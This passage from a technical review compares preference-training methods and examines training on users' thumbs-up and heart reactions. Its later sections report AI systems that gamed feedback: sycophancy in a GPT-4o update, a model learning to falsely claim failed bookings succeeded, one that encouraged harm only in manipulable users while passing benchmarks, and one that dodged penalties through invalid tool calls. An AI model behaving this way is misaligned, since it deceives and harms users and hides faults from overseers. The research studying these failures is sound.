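### Adding ratings to comparisons

If comparisons give a reliable order and labels or ratings give a sense of size, it seems natural to collect both. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add to each comparison the difference between the two responses' ratings. Their first method, RDPO, uses the loss

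−log σ(implicit reward gap − (β / β₁) · rating gap)

A smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. The rating gap acts as a margin that the policy has to exceed. For the record with an implicit reward gap of 0.8, the ordinary DPO loss is 0.37 and the gradient weight is 0.31. If the chosen response is rated 2 points higher and β₁ equals β, the loss rises to 1.46 and the weight to 0.77, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart.

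Their second method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

(rating gap − implicit reward gap)² / 2V

where V is the assumed variance of the errors in the rating gaps. Because this is a separate term, a developer can leave it out for records that have no ratings.

Ratings help most when one response is much better than the other, because raters then almost always prefer the better one, whatever the exact gap. When the true reward gap is 5, raters choose the worse response about once in 150 comparisons, and when it is 10, about once in 22,000. A modest dataset of comparisons will contain no such mistakes in either case, so it cannot distinguish the two gaps, but a rating can. Correspondingly, the error bound for DPO grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, whereas the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially if the ratings are accurate.

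Viano and colleagues also prove that RDPO's error bound is no worse than DPO's, up to a constant, even when the ratings are poor. But this requires setting β₁ according to how accurate the ratings are, which a developer usually doesn't know. They tested this by swapping the two ratings in up to 30 percent of records. With β₁ = 1/40, performance dropped quickly as the share of swaps grew, but with β₁ = 1/10 it hardly changed. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half the records had ratings. Across three base models and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations and came second or third in the rest.

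None of these methods accounts for how high the ratings are. A pair rated 9 and 7 has the same effect as a pair rated 3 and 1. Viano and colleagues point out that a model should imitate both responses in the first pair and forget both in the second, but they leave the use of individual ratings as an open problem.

### Do ratings and comparisons measure the same thing?

Combining unpaired feedback with comparisons makes most sense if both reflect the same reward function. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this by collecting ratings from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons of the same responses. They then checked whether each pair of ratings favoured the same response as the comparison did.

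| | Human annotators | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a preference by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper reports that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60 percent of the time, but most of that disagreement comes from ties, which are common on a seven-point scale. Among pairs where both methods yielded a preference, the preferences contradicted each other in 34 percent of cases for humans and 38 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of this is noise, since human annotators agreed with each other on only about 63 percent of comparisons, and the contradictions were concentrated among responses of similar quality. But some of it seems to come from the difference between rating and comparing. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them one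 at a time marked it down for its density.

The way humans judged the responses also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When humans judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate over the base model by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When humans judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. An experiment that evaluates DPO and a label-based method with pairwise judgments may therefore favour DPO slightly.

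Later studies reach different conclusions about which kind of feedback is more trustworthy, partly because they measure different things. In the painting experiment, experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them, with scores of 0.795 and 0.697 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Each expert made many more comparisons than ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher for comparisons after they equalised the number of judgments.

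Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite weakness in language models acting as judges. When they rewrote a judge's lower-ranked response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the judge changed its preference in about 35 percent of cases if it compared the responses and in 9 percent if it scored them separately. For responses that followed their instructions equally well, the four judges gave identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons. Part of the stability of separate scoring may be a lack of sensitivity, since a judge that gives nearly every response the same score will rarely change its preference. But a judge that must choose between two equally good responses has to use some other difference between them, and in these tests it often used tone.

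## Do distributional and unpaired methods train better models than pairwise ones?

In the 2024 papers that introduced them, AOT and KTO both trained models that scored higher than DPO's on several benchmarks. But nearly all of those experiments used comparison data, so they mostly compare loss functions. They provide little evidence about unpaired feedback as people would give it, or about a model's worst outputs.

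### AOT on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

Melnyk and colleagues fine-tuned five instruction-following models on UltraFeedback. They compared AOT with DPO, KTO and Identity Policy Optimization (IPO), a pairwise method that uses least squares to pull the gap in each pair toward a fixed target. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers on 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. They used Llama-3-70B as the judge for all five models and, to limit costs, also used GPT-4 only for Merlinite-7B.

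| Starting model | Judge | Before training | AOT, unpaired | AOT, paired | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B | GPT-4 | 17.1 | 31.3 | 29.9 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 24.9 |
| Merlinite-7B | Llama-3-70B | 28.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 35.7 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 5.6 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| Starling-LM-7B | Llama-3-70B | 14.3 | 34.4 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
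| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B | 25.4 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B | 25.6 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 27.4 |

Both versions of AOT scored higher than the other methods on all five models, though paired AOT led IPO by only 0.4 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The margins also depend on the judge. The Merlinite models ranked in the same order under GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, but IPO's lead over DPO was 0.3 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 6.3 points with Llama-3-70B.

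Melnyk and colleagues repeated the training and evaluation of Merlinite with four random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance, using Llama-3-70B as the judge. The means and standard deviations were 48.1 ± 0.35 for unpaired AOT, 46.8 ± 1.48 for paired AOT, 45.7 ± 1.56 for IPO, 39.2 ± 2.35 for DPO and 33.8 ± 1.23 for KTO. AOT's lead over DPO is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over pairwise training in general is less certain, because IPO is also a pairwise method. Paired AOT leads IPO by 1.1 points, which is about one standard error of the difference. Unpaired AOT leads IPO by 2.4 points, or about three standard errors, but each method had only four runs. Both leads are smaller than IPO's 6.5-point lead over DPO.

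GPT-4's tendency to prefer long answers does not seem to have inflated AOT's score. On the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, the AOT model won 29.9 percent of comparisons, and 31.7 percent after a correction for length.

The methods scored similarly on benchmarks with known answers. The five trained versions of Merlinite were within 0.4 points of each other on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and within 0.3 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, scores ranged from 51.8 for unpaired AOT to 53.9 for KTO. The largest spread was on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Unpaired AOT scored 51.1, DPO 50.6 and IPO 46.5.

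### Unpaired training on data from pairs

The "unpaired" AOT runs in the table used paired feedback from UltraFeedback, which has a chosen and a rejected response to every prompt. The researchers split these pairs into two collections, but their published code adds AOT as an option inside DPO's loss function, which receives both responses to each prompt in the same batch. The runs therefore avoid the hardest case for unpaired AOT, in which the good and bad responses answer different prompts and the prompt offsets can distort the sorting. As with KTO on split pairs, any advantage over DPO must come from the loss.

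Two further experiments did start from judgments of single responses, using HelpSteer (about 35,000 rated responses) and the safety dataset BeaverTails (more than 300,000). Melnyk and colleagues added up each response's ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and safety, and labelled it good or bad depending on whether the total was above or below the median. They then trained Merlinite on these labels with unpaired AOT and with KTO. The two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other in eleven of twelve comparisons (six benchmarks for each dataset). The exception was TruthfulQA after training on BeaverTails, where AOT scored 56.3 and KTO 43.5, barely above Merlinite's 42.0 before this training.

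They did not report AlpacaEval scores for these runs. They also left out a pairwise baseline, arguing that only KTO and AOT apply to such data. But HelpSteer's annotators rated four responses per prompt, so one could pair responses with different ratings and train DPO on them. The experiments show that AOT works about as well as KTO on single-response labels, but without a DPO comparison they don't show whether either method makes better use of those labels than DPO would.

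### Why a win rate does not measure a distribution

AlpacaEval is itself a pairwise test, so it counts a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one as the same loss. Suppose the reference answers all have a quality of 5. One model's answers have a quality of 6 on 30 percent of prompts and 4 on the rest. A second model's answers are the same, except that 1 percent of them drop from 4 to −100. Both models win 30 percent of comparisons, but the second has a far worse tail, and its average quality is about 1 point lower.

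A higher AlpacaEval score is not evidence that AOT achieved its distributional aim for the model's outputs. The quantile plots cover only implicit rewards on logged responses. To test the aim, one would need to score the model's outputs externally and compare the quantiles of those scores, especially the lowest ones.

### KTO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO over a wider range of sizes, training Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on a mix of three comparison datasets. For KTO, they split each pair into a good and a bad response. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the target responses from supervised fine-tuning. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO was better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference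 was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO partly because DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO models kept their answers at roughly the same length as before. This advantage matters less in a pipeline such as Olmo 3's, where supervised fine-tuning comes first.

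The experiments also show that a loss may need little of the pair structure. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried an offline version of PPO that assigned a reward of +1 to every chosen response and −1 to every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, although it was sensitive to its settings.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tests whether KTO benefits from having both responses to a prompt. KTO still outperformed DPO when Llama 7B was trained on all the bad responses but only 10 percent of the good ones, with the weight of the good ones raised to 13.33. In another test, Mistral 7B was trained with KTO on the OpenAssistant dataset with only one response per prompt, which reduced the data by 72 percent. This model won 63.1 percent of comparisons with the reference answers, against 65.2 percent for KTO on all the data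 and 60.0 percent for DPO. Each figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of nearly 4 points on either side, so the 3.1-point lead over DPO could easily be chance.

The difference was larger with human judges than with GPT-4 as the judge, and only the human result is statistically significant. In 214 comparisons per model, people preferred the model's answer to the reference answer 72.9 percent of the time for KTO trained on all the data and 62.1 percent of the time for DPO.

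In these tests KTO did not need the other half of each pair during training, although its labels still came from comparisons.

### What produced KTO's gains

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table includes TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
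|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO gained 13.5 points over DPO on GSM8K and 8.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, but lost 5.3 on TydiQA. The variant in the last row uses the same single-response labels as KTO and the same kind of reference point, but replaces the loss 1 − σ(·) with −log σ(·), the logarithmic form that DPO uses. It scored close to DPO on every benchmark in the table, so the unpaired format alone cannot explain KTO's gains. They seem to depend on how KTO's loss flattens for examples that conflict sharply with the policy.

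The gains also depend on the settings. KTO's score on BIG-Bench Hard ranged from 30.5 to 52.6 as the weight on good responses varied between 0.5 and 2. At the lowest weight, it scored 13.6 points lower than DPO.

A more recent experiment also favours the flatter loss. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) describes several training losses as estimates of the distance between the distributions of preferred and less-preferred responses. KTO corresponds to the total variation distance, and the classifier loss of Jung and colleagues to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Haldar and colleagues extended these losses from pairs to rankings of five responses and trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On the smallest model, the correlation between the ranking by the model's probabilities and the target ranking rose from 0.03 to 0.15 with the total-variation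 loss and to 0.10 with the Jensen–Shannon loss.

They also tested an extension of DPO to rankings. GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model, and total-variation training had a higher win rate than the DPO extension on all four models tested. The win rates were 81 percent for total variation and 57 percent for the DPO extension on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 55 and 49 percent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

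This result is somewhat surprising because Ethayarajh and colleagues predicted that DPO would do better than KTO when the preferences contain little noise and few cycles. Haldar and colleagues ranked responses by a reward model's scores, which rules out cycles, and kept only rankings whose adjacent scores were well separated. But their total-variation loss omits KTO's reference point, so their result does not directly test the prediction.

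### Were the methods tuned equally?

The papers report conflicting results for KTO and DPO. On AlpacaEval, KTO beat DPO in the Zephyr experiment, but DPO beat KTO on all five models in the AOT experiments. KTO's large gain on GSM8K also did not recur in the AOT experiments, where its scores were between 0.4 points lower and 1.9 points higher than DPO's. Both sets of experiments trained on UltraFeedback, but they used different starting models, training settings and formats for the mathematics questions.

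KTO's last place in Melnyk and colleagues' table may partly reflect the learning rate, if they used one suited to DPO throughout. They report no separate tuning of the learning rate for each method. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. At 8 billion parameters they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, ten times DPO's default. In most of their own experiments, however, they used DPO's default for every method, which if anything put KTO at a disadvantage.

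They varied β for the different methods and settled on 0.01 for all of them because higher values generally lowered scores. They tuned AOT further, comparing penalties and batch sizes by AlpacaEval score, which is also the measure they use for their main result.

A comparison can be unfair even when the settings are identical, because two losses can move the policy different distances from the reference model in the same number of steps. One method may then score higher only because it moved the policy further, and the other might match it with a longer run or a smaller β. Rafailov and colleagues controlled for this in their film-review experiment by comparing average rewards at equal KL divergence. The AOT and KTO benchmark results do not include such a comparison.

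Both methods are easy to try. In *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, an IBM talk at NeurIPS 2024, Mroueh announced that the TRL library had merged AOT and that industrial training workflows used it. The talk's abstract names no deployed model and gives no results from those workflows, so it is evidence that AOT is being used but not that it trains better models.

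### How much the data matters

The best loss can change with the data even when the prompts and the starting model stay the same. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. They tested DPO, KTO, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and their own two forms of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). APO-zero makes chosen responses more likely, and APO-down makes them less likely. An unpaired version of APO-zero is essentially KTO with its reference point fixed at zero.

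The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a mixture of difficult questions with known answers, on which the starting model scored 41.45.

| Source of the responses | DPO | KTO | APO-zero, unpaired | APO-zero | APO-down | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses, ranked by a judge | +1.10 | +2.10 | −0.40 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| The model's own responses, ranked by a judge | +4.00 | +3.50 | +4.35 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
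| The model's own response and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | +0.55 | +3.75 | +1.40 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.65 |
| The model's own response and a new one by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −3.25 | −2.70 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

These results come from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by their score on the benchmark itself, so they overstate the gains a developer could expect. Still, the rankings change considerably between datasets. APO-down is the best loss on the first dataset and the worst on the last two. KTO beats unpaired APO-zero on the first and third datasets and loses to it on the other two, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that neither is the clear winner. KTO's reference point thus helps on some datasets and hurts on others, although removing it lowered the GSM8K score in the Zephyr experiment.

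KTO also beats DPO on three of the four datasets here. Two of KTO's authors also worked on this study, so the result is not independent evidence for the method. On the other hand, all methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, one twenty-fifth of the rate recommended for KTO.

Changing the data often had a larger effect than changing the loss. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, isolated this effect by holding the loss fixed. For each prompt, they used a reward model to sort five responses from worst to best, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, they measured length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, averaged over three runs:

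- With the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.
- With the best response as the chosen one, replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6.

Improving the chosen response in a pair also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar in size, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

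They also give a theoretical reason why rejected responses can matter so little. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the policy generates the rejected ones during training. When β is small, DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half. The average gradient of the log-probability over a policy's own samples is zero, because its probabilities add up to one. The gradient terms from the rejected responses therefore nearly cancel, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a weak KL penalty. In the corresponding experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and plain supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8.

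However, a developer cannot always replace preference training with supervised fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, DPO improved the model, while further supervised training on the chosen responses made it worse. The Tülu model in Pan and colleagues' study started at 12.7 on AlpacaEval, so it had much to gain from imitating better answers.

High-quality chosen responses are also not enough by themselves. In the last two datasets of the table, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. Training with APO-zero raised the score by 7.65 points when GPT-4-turbo revised the model's answer and lowered it by 1.70 points when GPT-4-turbo wrote a new one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that revision works better because it keeps most of the original wording, so the two responses differ mainly in ways that affect quality. Two separately written answers also differ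 in style and structure, and a contrastive loss trains the model on those differences too. This explanation is compatible with the finding that the size of the quality gap matters little, because a pair with a small gap can still differ in many irrelevant ways.

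## What happened when models were trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down?

In most of the experiments above, annotators or judge models compared or rated responses, and researchers converted their judgments into good and bad labels. Companies that run chatbots also collect labels directly from users, who can click a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart on a single response. These labels are already unpaired and cost almost nothing to collect. But only some users click, and each one judges an answer to their own question.

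### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on April 28.

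The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI writes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. But the update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It reports no training run without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy that data caused.

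OpenAI's checks before release also relied on user approval. In A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new model and others the old one, users seemed to like the new version. A test based on approval is unlikely to detect that a model has learned to win approval through sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

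### Heart reactions as a reward

An experiment at Meta shows more clearly what such a reward does, because the researchers varied only its weight. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response, as its signal. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of responses do, so they raised the share of responses with hearts in the training data to 10 percent. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example, even though most users who leave no heart have expressed no opinion.

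They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using this classifier and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
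| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase raised hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 responses. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent.

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation, in some cases turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

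The classifier was good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier models not trained on it, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. That link between hearts and continued use may not hold once a model gets extra hearts by ending conversations.

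### A model that manipulated 2 percent of its users

An average over a million prompts can also hide what happens to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeated a cycle:

1. The model holds conversations with simulated users.
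2. A second language model, playing the user, rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO trains the model on these labels.

In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

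In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues call these users gameable. The others gave high ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

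The good feedback from the other 98 percent of users could not prevent this, because the prompt included the user's profile and the policy could respond differently to different users. Suppose the 98 percent always give the model an 8, while gameable users give 4 to honest advice and 10 to encouragement. If the model encourages only the gameable users, its average rating rises from 7.92 to 8.04, and a developer who watches only the average sees a small improvement.

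Keeping only the most extreme ratings can also give a small group more influence. If gameable users are 2 percent of all users, they can supply up to 32 percent of the thumbs-up that are kept when the developer selects from all conversations together and theirs score highest.

The model learned to target gameable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility, and it learned faster when they differed from other users only in preferring red to blue. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, the model still detected differences during the conversation, though less accurately. In this last test, half the users were gameable, and 75 percent of conversations with them were harmful, compared with 20 percent with the others.

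Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the problem. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the model scored the same as before training, presumably because the benchmark prompts lacked the cues it had learned to respond to. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, improved benchmark scores but reduced the harm only a little. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

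These users rewarded harm because the researchers designed them to, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would. Ratings from real users give similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a story of persecution or scripting messages to a partner. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

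The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, and many expressed regret. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings may therefore miss harms that users don't notice. The data is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

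### Who gives feedback, and on what

Users rarely rate responses. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of 372 developers using a coding assistant, about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6 percent) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Suppose users like 900 of 1,000 answers and dislike the rest, and they rate 1 percent of the answers they like and 5 percent of those they dislike. The developer then receives 9 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down. Only 64 percent of the ratings are positive, although users liked 90 percent of the answers.

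This distortion doesn't harm training as long as the two rates are the same everywhere. It lowers the log-odds of a good label by log 5 ≈ 1.6 for every response, which is equivalent to a stricter threshold and keeps the responses in the same order. If the rates differ between topics, each topic in effect gets its own threshold. If they depend on the response itself, the distortion changes which response looks better. The heart reactions had this problem because a goodbye attracted hearts whether or not it was a good answer.

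*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a correction for estimates of average quality. The correction groups conversations by topic, finds the share of positive ratings in each group, and weights each group by its share of all traffic. For example, suppose writing makes up 80 percent of traffic and coding 20 percent, but each supplies half the ratings. If 90 percent of writing ratings and 50 percent of coding ratings are positive, the raw average is 70 percent and the corrected average is 82 percent.

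This method assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. The 1,000 answers in the example are all on one topic, so the correction would leave the estimate at 64 percent.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports several such patterns from the development of Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. As in the earlier example of writing and coding prompts, the ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict the label from the use alone, without judging the response.

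The people who rate can also change over time. In the Claude ratings, conversations that could distort beliefs or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possibility they give is that as models improve, complaints about basic mistakes become rarer and other conversations make up more of the sample.

A model can influence which of its outputs receive labels. In March 2026, the company Cursor described how it trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, such as whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply. Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours. In an A/B test, edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies were 3.13 percent less common.

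*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Training on hearts, by contrast, had made Meta's models ask fewer questions, so the direction of the error depends on which outputs a company labels and how.

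### Would pairwise votes have the same problems?

Asking users to choose between two responses to the same prompt would remove some of these faults. Both responses would come at the same point in the same conversation, so the topic and any goodwill at the end of the conversation would affect them equally. The developer would also learn which response the user preferred, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show how the user would have rated an alternative.

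Training on unpaired labels seems to work almost as well as training on pairs when these distortions are absent. Han and colleagues took an open dataset of comparisons, kept one randomly chosen response from each pair, and trained a reward model on the resulting good and bad labels. Its accuracy on new pairs was only about 3 percent lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. But unlike in real user feedback, the random choice made every prompt equally likely to get a good or a bad label, so a model couldn't predict the label from the prompt.

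Rewards from models trained on comparisons are also hard to compare across prompts. Nie and colleagues first looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average reward, but this over-represented role-play and romance by a factor of four. Longer conversations also received lower scores, and the pairwise loss does not correct such offsets between prompts. They switched to selecting prompts whose responses varied most in reward.

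Pairwise votes would not help if users prefer the worse response. A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery would probably also choose it over an honest answer. The simulated ratings favoured encouragement over sound advice, and simulated comparisons could have done the same. Williams and colleagues did not test a pairwise method, but supervised fine-tuning on the highest-rated conversations gave similar results, more slowly and less reliably, so KTO is not the only method that produces this behaviour.

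Pairwise data also provides some evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests generally include both side-by-side preferences and thumbs ratings. The tests of the GPT-4o update looked favourable overall, but OpenAI doesn't give separate results for each measure. The Olmo 3 model mentioned earlier also became more sycophantic after DPO.

Who gives the feedback may matter more than whether they judge one response or two. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the feedback, the conversation can reveal which of them are easy to manipulate, and it still would if they chose between two responses instead of rating one.

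Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts, which were designed to elicit responses that could distort beliefs or actions. This did not substantially change the share of responses that could do so. The preference model thus seems to encourage such responses less than raw user ratings would, but it does not reliably discourage them.

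Comparisons by trained annotators can also fail as a target. They were the main source of reward for Meta's AI characters, and the twelfth version won 70.7 percent of comparisons when scored by the reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7 percent when scored by the one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, a measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and now aim to keep such win rates below 65 percent. They cite the same failure as a reason not to use thumbs-up predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, and now use them only to help rank candidate responses for supervised fine-tuning.

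## Can training control the worst part of a model's own outputs?

AOT orders log ratios on logged responses, but a training method has to sample and score the model's own responses to limit how bad they can be. The score usually comes from a cost model, a network that learns from human judgments to give higher scores to more harmful responses. The developer can then limit either the average score or the highest scores.

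### Safe RLHF and the average cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. For each pair of responses, annotators chose the more helpful one and, independently, the more harmful one. They also labelled each response by itself as safe or unsafe. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model C(x, y) learned from the harmfulness comparisons through the usual pairwise loss, and from the labels through an extra term for each response:

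−log σ(s · C(x, y)), where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one

The extra term is the threshold model of unpaired feedback with the threshold set to zero, so a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses on every prompt. Training reduced harm much less when a plain safety classifier supplied the costs, so the comparisons mattered too.

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. Their program maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.1 percent of the original model's responses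 harmful, and 2.5 percent of the final model's.

A limit on the average cost can therefore work well in practice, but it allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. Suppose a reference model's four equally likely responses each have a cost of 0, and the trained model's have costs of −20, −20, −20 and 30. The average falls from 0 to −7.5, while the worst cost rises from 0 to 30.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, penalises max(C, 0) instead of C, so a very safe response cannot offset a harmful one. In the example, this penalty rises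 from 0 to 7.5.

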